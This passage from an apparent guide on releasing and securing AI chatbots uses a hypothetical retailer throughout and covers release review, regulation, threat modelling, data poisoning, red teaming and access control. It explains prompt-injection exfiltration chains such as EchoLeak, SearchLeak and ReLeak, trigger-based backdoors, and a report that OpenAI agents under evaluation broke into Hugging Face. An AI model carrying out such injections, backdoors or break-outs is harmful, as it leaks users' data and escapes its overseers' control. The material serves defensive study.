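In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said in a public statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this person had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes, but did not name them or explain how they had done it.

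In response, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that automated systems missed. The second promise addresses the cause most directly, because a review that employees can skip depends on their good behaviour. The retailer could make review harder to skip by having its servers load only prompts with a second person's recorded approval, and by removing everyone's right to edit the live prompt directly. It would still need a way to bypass review in an emergency, with an alert to managers whenever someone uses it.

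### When the supplier changes

When GitLab replaces a model supplier, its *AI Continuity Plan* requires the new supplier to pass privacy, security and contract reviews. GitLab then gives customers 30 days' notice, during which they can object, and the code must pass a readiness review before a gradual rollout. If GitLab switches to another model from an existing supplier and the processing doesn't otherwise materially change, it updates its documentation but doesn't notify customers.

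This division suits the plan's purpose of preventing suppliers from training their models on customers' content, because a new supplier means another company receives the data. But two models from the same supplier can behave differently, so the division is a poor guide to when a company should repeat its quality and security tests. GitLab can usually redirect requests to another model outside its monthly release cycle. A company that can do this has to test whenever it switches models, since no new version of the product will trigger the tests. GitLab does plan a small-scale test when it has to change models because of a supplier's new terms.

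A supplier that changes a hosted model without notice is harder to deal with, because the retailer sends its requests to the same address as before but a different model answers them. ETSI recommends in provision 5.4.1-3 that developers help their customers evaluate changes, for example through early access to new models and versioned interfaces, which let a customer name the exact version it wants. Naming a version removes much of the problem but may not remove all of it, because the supplier can still alter the filters around the model and will eventually retire the version.

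ETSI also says that companies that run AI systems "shall" tell users before they update a model. The retailer might be unable to meet this requirement alone, because it can't warn customers about an update that it first learns of from their complaints. It therefore needs a contract that obliges the supplier to give it advance notice, but a small retailer may have little power to get one.

The remaining defence is to keep testing. The retailer can send the chatbot the same set of refund requests every night, with the payment tool disconnected, and compare the results. Suppose, as before, that the old model passes one request in ten to a person and its replacement passes only one in forty. With 200 test requests, the number passed to a person would fall from about 20 to about 5, which would almost never happen by chance. With 20 requests, it would fall from about 2 to zero or one, which could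 easily happen even if the model hadn't changed. Even a large test set detects only changes in the behaviour it covers. When the results shift, the safest response is to turn off automatic refunds and send requests to staff until someone has repeated the review.

### What the law requires before release

In the United States, OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies, though its rules on high-impact AI exempt the intelligence services. An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it. If the agency cannot see the supplier's model or code, it must test another way, such as by querying the system and observing its outputs. It must also complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

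These duties carried over from the Biden administration to the Trump administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

Small, short pilots are exempt from these practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where it can. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

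Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and some did not reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

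Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. FedScoop noted that the change freed the Energy Department's two uses from the requirements. The new classifications may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, any tiered system creates an incentive to classify low, and the people who classify a system are often the ones who would have to do the extra work. When an agency decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses does not qualify, OMB requires a written explanation and a public summary of the decision.

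The memorandum does not bind private companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

The EU's AI Act covers private companies, but its main pre-release duties are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed both dates through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on July 8. It took effect on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for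 the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Once the rules apply, the developer of an applicant-ranking tool will have to run a risk management process, write technical documentation and test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The developer must also assess whether the tool conforms to the Act before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. The retailer, as the employer using the tool, will have to assign competent people to oversee it.

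Some duties already apply. Since August 2, 2026, the refund chatbot has had to be designed so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act also bans some uses outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces, and internal review cannot make them lawful. EU data protection law requires a company to assess high-risk processing of personal data before it begins, and a tool that ranks applicants would normally qualify. The retailer's lawyers therefore need to start work on the ranking tool well before December 2027.

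### Central boards and product teams

A company can give approval power to a central board or leave it with the team that builds the product. The main advantage of a board is its independence from the product team, which has spent months on the feature, has probably promised a launch date, and may have stopped noticing its faults. A board also reviews many products, so it can recognise a problem that another team has already had.

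The product team knows more about the system than a review board does. Its engineers know that the refund tool checks each payment separately, which made the split refund on the coffee machine possible. A board that meets monthly and reads a ten-page summary would probably miss this unless someone told it where to look.

Leaving reviews to the product team is also faster. Microsoft does nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, or about ten every working day, which is more than a single committee could study carefully. A specialist office could handle the Sensitive Uses cases, which come to about two a day. Microsoft therefore has trained employees in the product groups handle everyday questions, while the Office of Responsible AI advises on sensitive cases. A council led by two senior executives meets quarterly to oversee the programme. In its account of how releases work, the company does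 not say who gives the final approval or what happens when a product team and the central office disagree.

GitLab also splits the work. Its validation and feature teams choose models and review the results together, while the legal department decides separately whether a model is acceptable. For urgent evaluations of open-source models, GitLab shortens the process to five days, ending in a go or no-go decision. The feature team accepts the risk that the legal department will reject a model that has passed the technical tests. GitLab judges its validation process mainly by turnaround time, with a target of five working days for a model from an existing supplier. Turnaround time doesn't show how careful a review was, so a company that tracks it should also count the faults that reviewers missed and customers later found.

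Someone must then accept the residual risk. OMB wants agencies to assign this decision to trained, accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose people responsible for the programme's results. The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments before deciding. The reviewer can object freely because they have no launch date to meet. An official who overrules an objection must do so knowingly and sign the decision.

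This works well for the refund chatbot. The head of customer service has the authority to change how the chatbot operates, and has a strong reason to read the reviewer's objections carefully because false refunds come out of that department's budget. For the ranking tool, the personnel director would sign, but rejected applicants would bear most of the harm, and the director might never hear about it. The retailer therefore has good reason to let the independent reviewer block the release of a system like this, and to offer applicants a review by a person, as OMB requires agencies to do where appropriate.

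## Assessing security before release

The official who approves the refund chatbot can accept only the risks that someone has found and written down. A security assessment identifies these risks, starting with a threat model and ending with tests and a record of the risks that remain. In February 2026, Microsoft published guidance on adapting threat models to AI systems, and its main steps suit the retailer well.

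### An assessment of the refund chatbot

The reviewer starts by listing assets, the things worth protecting. Customers' addresses and the shop's money are easy to name, but Microsoft warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as correct answers and users' trust. The list should also include physical safety, because a customer may ask whether a broken kettle is still safe to use, and a wrong answer could lead to an electric shock.

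Next, the reviewer diagrams the system as it actually runs and marks every place where text from outsiders can enter the context. The customer's message and the comments on help pages are obvious entry points. Order records are easier to overlook because they come from the retailer's own database, but they may include a delivery note that a customer wrote.

The reviewer then lists the actions the chatbot must never take, such as showing one customer's order to another. Code should enforce these limits wherever possible, because an instruction in the system prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent it.

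The reviewer identifies threats by asking how text at each entry point could lead to a forbidden action and who would gain from it. Microsoft also counts accidents as threats, such as a user treating a wrong answer as expert judgement.

Microsoft advises teams choosing controls to assume that the model will sometimes misinterpret its input, and to limit the damage when it does. For example, the order lookup can take the account number from the customer's login and ignore any account number in the model's request. An attacker who controls the model's requests then still cannot use it to fetch another customer's order. This control adds almost no delay or staff work, but Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that others slow the system down or need staff to approve actions. If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft recommends rethinking the feature.

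Testers then attack the controls by trying to trick the chatbot in conversation and by sending requests straight to the refund code, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The direct requests give a clear pass or fail because ordinary code behaves the same way each time. The reviewer records the remaining risk, and the official decides whether to accept it.

For four threats, the result might look like this:

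| Step | Stranger gets an address | Customer gets false refunds | Link to a fake refund site | Unsafe advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | Customers' privacy | Shop's money | Customers' card details | Customers' safety |
| Entry point | Customer's message | Customer's message; delivery note | Comment on a help page | Honest question |
| Must never | Show an order to another account | Refund over 50 euros per order without a person's approval | Send customers to an outside site | Call damaged electrical goods safe |
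| Control | Lookup uses the account number from the login | Caps in code, per order and per month | Filter that removes outside links | Fixed warning; staff take over |
| Test | Two test accounts request each other's orders | Direct requests to the refund code; attempted fraud in conversation | Planted comments on a copy of the pages | Many wordings of the question |
| Residual risk | Thief with a customer's password | False claims below the caps | Misleading text without a link | Wording that does not trigger the warning |

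A full assessment would also cover leaks through retrieved documents, floods of requests and attempts to copy the model.

### Whether impact should set the priority

Many companies rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems because it makes severe but rare failures look unimportant. In a product with a billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Staff might handle rare, severe failures individually, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

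The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on scale. If the retailer's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about once every three years. The example is also a weak argument against multiplying, because a company that multiplied impact by the expected number of failures, instead of the chance of failure in one interaction, would already have accounted for scale.

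Estimates of how likely a failure is can be unreliable because attackers can change how often it happens. A fraudster who finds a wording that produces false refunds can turn a rare failure into a common one by reusing it, and nobody can reliably predict how soon that will happen.

Still, the retailer can't decide how to use its engineers' limited time by ranking threats on impact alone. Suppose the engineers have 20 days, and either of two threats could expose every customer's address. In the first, the order lookup lacks an account check, so any customer could read other people's orders. Adding the check would take one day. In the second, an intruder at the model's supplier could read the addresses in the retailer's conversations. Replacing addresses with placeholders before sending the text would take all 20 days.

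The two threats have equal impact. If the retailer estimates the chance of the first at one in two over the next year, and the second at one in 200, a day spent on the first removes 2,000 times as much risk as a day spent on the second. These estimates are rough, but they would have to be extremely wrong to make the second threat the higher priority.

Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it rates the severity of reported flaws in its AI systems. A sensible compromise is to use impact to decide which threats need a written plan, and likelihood and the cost of a fix to decide what engineers do first. The plan for a break-in at the supplier could be cheap, such as a draft letter to customers and a contract clause requiring prompt notice.

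### Checking models, data and tools from outside

The threat model also has to cover the parts the retailer did not make. A company that downloads a model should first confirm that it has the file the publisher released. Booth and colleagues recommend that publishers provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures so that companies can check this. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. An attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and the hash, but cannot produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's secret key. Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the publisher's model is safe.

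Some model files can also run hidden code when a program loads them. Booth and colleagues suggest considering storage formats that reduce this danger and recommend scanning models for malware and backdoors before use. The retailer rents its model over the internet, so it has no file to scan and must rely on the supplier to check the model.

The origin of the training data is often harder to establish. NIST's profile only recommends that model producers consider disclosing it, so the retailer may have to record it as unknown. If the retailer later fine-tunes a model on its own support conversations, it can and should check that data itself.

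Third-party tools also need a security review. Suppose a retailer gives its model access to a courier company's parcel-tracking tool. The tool's description and results enter the model's context, so anyone who breaks into the courier's systems can add text to that context. The retailer should review the tool again when its description changes, and send the tool only the parcel number.

Licences are more a matter for lawyers than for security testers. A licence may forbid commercial use of a model or dataset, or set conditions for fine-tuned versions. NIST's profile lists contracts as a source of security requirements but does not cover intellectual property risk, so a security team that follows it could still miss a licence problem.

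A supplier's test results can help the retailer choose a model if the retailer asks which version the supplier tested, in which languages and with which filters on. The retailer should keep these results with its approval records. Microsoft warns that without clear records of a model's origin, modifications and approval status, a company will find it hard to trace a security problem to its source.

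### Data poisoning

An attacker can poison a model by planting harmful examples in its training data, often to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

A release test can miss a backdoor completely, because the tester would have to type a trigger that only the attacker knows. If the trigger were ten random lower-case letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities.

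Attackers may need little data to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They planted training documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

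Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. But they also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model they trained from scratch was small compared with today's leading models, so the figure of 250 may not hold for those.

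Checking each dataset separately may not be enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

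Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists help the model link German to the name rather than to the task. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation.

The researchers found a weaker effect with a more worrying behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as an untrained one. When most of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but only under the same prompt.

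These were small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. But a company that buys support conversations and mixes them with its own could realistically be in that situation. Such a company should test the model trained on the whole mixture, and keep the data so investigators can examine it if something goes wrong. Limits enforced in code remain the best protection, because a cap on refunds works even if the model has a backdoor.

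### Automated attacks, expert red teams and independent testers

An automated attack suite is a program that sends a system many attacks and scores the responses. Once someone has built it, each run takes little effort, so the retailer can repeat it after every change to the model or system prompt.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a site where people practise attacking language models. Users eventually succeeded at 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with some automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attacked by hand. People working by hand were sometimes much faster on challenges that required creative reasoning.

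The gap between automated and manual sessions probably overstates the benefit of automation. The researchers had to infer which sessions were automated, and one of their starting rules classed those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The comparison is therefore partly between persistent users and casual ones. Users who can write an attack program may also be more skilled to begin with.

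AI models can now run such attacks themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult tasks. Models have improved considerably since then.

A test suite that only replays old attacks can make a system look more secure than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

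A suite also misses any kind of harm its designers left out. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compares this to research on bank security. For years cryptographers studied the mathematics of their systems, while nearly all cash machine fraud came from faulty software and careless procedures. In Gaikwad's small test, an openly available model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 (9.3%) to the 375 versions of those requests in five other languages.

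The exact rate is uncertain because Gaikwad used machine translation and another model judged the responses. The whole experiment ran on one computer in about two hours, which shows how much automation can do once a person has noticed a gap. The result supports Gaikwad's claim that someone has to notice what is missing from the list, but it doesn't prove that this person must come from outside the company.

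Expert red teams can notice such gaps because they study the particular product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's team first asks what harm a system could do and then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematical ones, and that the most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the team used prompt injection to discover internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

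*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions (2026)* also contrasts human testers with automated agents, based on the instructions they receive. People can use judgement to turn a description of the situation into a plan of attack. Automated agents need instructions that specify the attack methods in detail, but testers can use these agents on any interface.

The main drawback of using experts is the time they need. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had completed just over 80 operations since 2021, far fewer than the number of AI releases the company now reviews in a year. Experts can therefore examine only a small share of products closely. They may also share the developers' blind spots if they work for the same company and speak the same languages.

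Independent testers bring different backgrounds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large example, a three-week public competition with 464 participants and 40,000 dollars in prizes. The participants were outsiders, but the organisers were not wholly independent because AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored the competition.

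Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a product review. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked for the action in most scenarios, and a model judged the answer.

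About 272,000 attack attempts produced 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

For a release decision, the number of scenarios in which an attack worked is more informative than the success rate per attempt, which counts every failed draft. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A retailer that looked only at the 0.5% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 might think the model almost immune.

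Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made the competition easier than a real attack. But they could not adapt an attack over several turns with the agent, which made it harder. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real agents will fail.

The results also help explain why it is useful to have many testers. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One participant contributed every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hired three testers might well have missed that person. The prizes came to less than five dollars per successful attack, not counting the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the results.

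The retailer could reasonably run an automated test suite after every change, and hire an expert for several days before launch and whenever the chatbot gets a new tool. Independent testers would be most useful for the applicant-ranking system and for launches in new languages. The official who signs off on the release decides separately how many failed attacks are enough to justify it.

### Isolating the tests

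Testing an agent can do real damage. If testers use a shop's live refund tool, every successful attack costs the shop money, and a test of the order lookup could expose a real customer's address. Testers may also turn off safeguards to learn what a model can do without them, as OpenAI did in its cybersecurity evaluations. The test environment must then isolate actions that those safeguards would normally stop, so that they don't affect outside systems.

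*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research on how OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities. Such models may need an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks.

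The retailer's chatbot has to reach the supplier's model over the internet, so an air gap would be impractical. The retailer can instead test a copy of the system with invented customers and a fake payment service that records refunds without paying them. The copy should have its own passwords, which do not work on the live system, and a firewall should block every outside connection except the one to the supplier. If the firewall fails, the separate passwords still protect the live system. The copy should otherwise use the same prompts, tools and access rules as the live chatbot, since an attack that fails against different rules might succeed against the real ones.

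## Controlling what data a chatbot can reach

The access rules that the test copy shares with the live chatbot must specify whose permissions apply when the chatbot fetches data. The chatbot could use the permissions of its own account, those of the signed-in user, or a narrower permission that the retailer's code issues for one task.

### One question under three kinds of permission

Suppose a logged-in customer called Anna asks, "Where is my order?" Many chatbots would look it up through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This account must be able to read every customer's orders, because any customer might write in. The model requests Anna's latest order and the database returns it. But if Anna types a stranger's order number and the model passes it on, the database returns that order too, because the service account can read every order and, as with McHire,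 nothing checks whether Anna is allowed to see this one.

If the lookup runs with Anna's own permissions, the database returns only her orders, whatever the model requests. Taking the account number from the login, as in the security assessment, achieves this. Visitors who have not logged in get only the help pages.

A retailer's chatbot could expose other customers' orders when support staff use it, because staff are allowed to read any order. Suppose an employee takes over a conversation with a customer, Anna, and asks the chatbot to draft a reply. Anna's earlier messages are still in the chatbot's context, and one of them might contain an instruction to fetch a stranger's order. If the chatbot runs with the employee's permissions, it could follow that instruction. The retailer should keep the chatbot limited to Anna's permissions for the whole conversation and let the employee look up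 anything else in a separate window.

A permission for one task is narrower still. The retailer's code could issue a token, a short-lived digital pass, that lets the chatbot read the delivery status of Anna's open orders for the next five minutes. The chatbot could answer her question but could not read her address or last year's purchases. The drawback is that engineers have to define a permission for each kind of task. Ordinary code also has to set the limits, because if the model could obtain any permission it requested, an attacker who controlled the model could too.

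| Permission | Anna asks about her own order | Anna asks for a stranger's order | An attacker controls the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service account | Correct answer | The model may reveal it | Every customer's orders |
| Anna's own | Correct answer | Nothing to reveal | Anna's orders and address |
| One task | Correct answer | Nothing to reveal | Delivery status of her open orders |

Companies can also check both the agent's permissions and the user's. *Composite identity* (GitLab, 2025) describes a single token that identifies both the agent's service account and the person who made the request. GitLab grants access to a project only if both are allowed to open it, and its records still show that an agent acted. Scheduled agents are an exception because no person starts them, so reviewers should examine their service accounts' permissions especially closely.

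Some developers instead give the chatbot broad access and write in the system prompt that it must never reveal other customers' data. This instruction doesn't control access, because another customer's order details are already in the context by the time it matters, and the only remaining protection is how the model responds. A database that denies a request does so on every attempt, whereas if a model withheld the details in 999 out of 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting them at least once.

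### Retrieval that respects access rights

Access to orders is fairly simple to control because each order belongs to one customer, but access to documents is harder. Suppose the retailer also gives its employees an assistant that searches internal files. Some files are for everyone, some for one department, and a few for two or three people. The assistant searches an index, which is a copy of the files' text arranged for fast searching. If the program that builds the index copies the text without the access rights, anyone who can use the assistant can read everything in the index.

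Permission-aware retrieval starts when the program builds the index. It copies each document's access control list, which names the people and groups allowed or forbidden to open the document. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes storing these rights in fields of the index, under fixed identity numbers. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for sharing files within a company.) Copying the rights correctly takes some care because a file may have stricter rights than its folder, and a group may contain other groups. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Amazon's service collects the rights for sites, libraries and individual files and works out who belongs to nested groups.

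When an employee asks a question, the application sends the employee's identity along with the search. Under the rule in AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, the search returns a document only if the employee or one of their groups is on the allow list and neither the employee nor any of their groups is on the deny list. The application must take the identity from the login, never from the conversation. In the simplest of Microsoft's four methods for its search service, the application passes the identity as plain text and the service compares it with text stored beside each document. A bug that sends the wrong name would then return the wrong person's files.

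The filter has to run before any document enters the context, for the same reason that instructions don't work as access control. It should also run before the search picks its best results. Otherwise, the search might pick the five closest matches for a warehouse employee, and the filter would remove all five if they were finance files the employee isn't allowed to read. The employee would get nothing, even if the sixth match was a guide they could have read.

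The copied access rights go out of date. If the index updates at midnight and a manager removes someone from a project at nine in the morning, that person can still reach the project's files through the assistant for 15 hours. Amazon's service avoids this delay for some sources, including SharePoint and Google Drive, by checking in the original system whether the employee still has access to each document the search has found. Microsoft also offers a version that searches SharePoint directly, so it doesn't need a copy of the rights. Both methods depend on another system being available. If Microsoft's service can't evaluate the access rights, it returns an error rather than a partly filtered list. That is the right choice, though it means a fault in the permission system also stops the assistant.

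### Caches and memory

A chatbot that fetches data correctly can still leak it through a cache, which stores answers for reuse so that the model does not have to run again. Every customer who types "Where is my order?" sends the same text, so a cache that matched only the question would send Anna's delivery details to everyone who asked it later. The retailer can cache answers that draw only on public help pages, and should store any other answer under the account that received it.

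An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can reveal information to users who have since lost access to it. In March, an employee might ask about a planned shop closure. If the employee loses access to those files in April, the assistant could still repeat the answer from memory. Each remembered fact therefore needs a link to its source document, so that the system can delete the fact or check the user's rights again.

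An attacker may also write to a chatbot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis disclosed in August 2026. It combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's lasting memory to leak sensitive data, and Microsoft has fixed it. The separation between accounts can also fail. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a flaw that leaked data from one ChatGPT account to another.

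### Files that too many people can open

Permission-aware retrieval enforces whatever access rights the files have, including those granted by mistake. Suppose someone in the personnel department shared a salary spreadsheet with "everyone in the company" in 2019 because a colleague couldn't open it. Nobody else noticed, because they would have had to know which folder to look in. If an employee now asks the assistant what managers earn, every access check will work correctly and the assistant will give the figures.

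The chatbot increases the risk of exposure even though it leaves formal permissions unchanged and any employee could already have opened the file. The spreadsheet was protected, though poorly, by being hard to find, and launching the chatbot removes that protection from every such file on the same day. The risk also grows if an outsider takes control of the chatbot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists earnings reports, salaries and acquisition plans among the files reachable through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with all of its user's permissions.

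A large company cannot realistically check every file before launch. The retailer can start with a few sites whose owners have reviewed the sharing settings, and add others later. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer supports this by letting an administrator limit its access to selected sites. On the remaining sites, a simple search for files that all staff can open and that contain words such as "salary" or "dismissal" would find many of the worst cases. The files' owners should then correct the sharing settings, because hiding the files only from the assistant would leave them open to anyone with the link.

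### How permitted access becomes a leak

Correct permissions limit what an outsider can steal through someone else's chatbot, but they don't prevent the theft. It is possible when the chatbot has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text, and can send data out, a combination Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

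Suppose an employee asks the retailer's internal assistant to summarise what suppliers have written about kettle prices. The search finds an email from a stranger that contains an indirect prompt injection. The model follows the injected instructions, finds confidential figures in its context and puts them into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the figures to the stranger's server as part of the address. No permission check would have failed, because the employee was allowed to see everything the assistant read.

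Removing any one of the three breaks this path. If the assistant can reach only public pages, the stranger learns nothing new. If it never reads text from outsiders, the stranger cannot give it instructions, although a dishonest employee still could. If it can't include outside images or links in its answers and has no tool for sending anything, the figures appear only on the screen of someone who is allowed to see them.

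Which one to remove depends on the product. The refund chatbot needs order data and has to read untrusted messages from customers, so the retailer should remove its means of sending data out. An assistant for the legal department might need both confidential files and web access. It could use separate conversations for the two, with no confidential files in the one that reads the web. Copying a summary from the web conversation into the other would bring the untrusted text with it.

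### EchoLeak and the leaks of 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's emails, files and chats, had all three conditions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval could place the email in the context beside internal documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers' own account, describes the underlying fault as text from outside the organisation directing the model to data from inside it without the user's consent.

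Several controls failed one after another. Microsoft's classifier, a program that looks for injected instructions, missed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but didn't recognise a different way of writing them. The browser loaded images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. It loaded them only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetched other addresses on request and passed the data on.

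The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails and files it had retrieved. Ravia adds that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the details became public on June 11, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, which makes it safer but may cause it to miss something relevant.

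These repairs closed one route, but researchers soon found others. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that required one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot neutralised dangerous content in its answers only after it had finished writing them, and by then the browser had already requested an image in the answer. The data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of approved sites and would fetch an image from any address.

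On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot. All of them began with an email that the employee didn't have to open, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). One sent data out through an image that Bing fetched. Another hid the data in a link inside a document that Copilot created, and the data left when Microsoft's systems later processed the file. In the third, Copilot ran a program that escaped the restrictions on its network access.

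The researchers reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the program flaw on September 17, the document flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15. The researchers knew of no affected customers. They work for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in describing them as a lasting problem, but the sequence of events supports that description. Data had already leaked through Bing in SearchLeak, and Varonis had then advised companies to review every approved site that fetches addresses supplied by users. Five months later, Microsoft was still closing a route through Bing.

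Other companies' products have had the same weakness. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect prompt injection that used Atlassian's assistant to send a customer's work tickets and internal documents to an attacker, despite a company-wide control on web search. An administrator who relied on that control would have wrongly believed that data could not leave this way.

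### Comparing the defences

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text so that it is separate from instructions, as Patel and colleagues suggested. GitLab puts job logs and code inside tags, and also has a filter that logs or blocks suspected injections. It warns that such measures reduce risk but do not guarantee complete protection. Tags barely reduce a chatbot's usefulness, so they are worth adding even though models sometimes follow instructions inside them.

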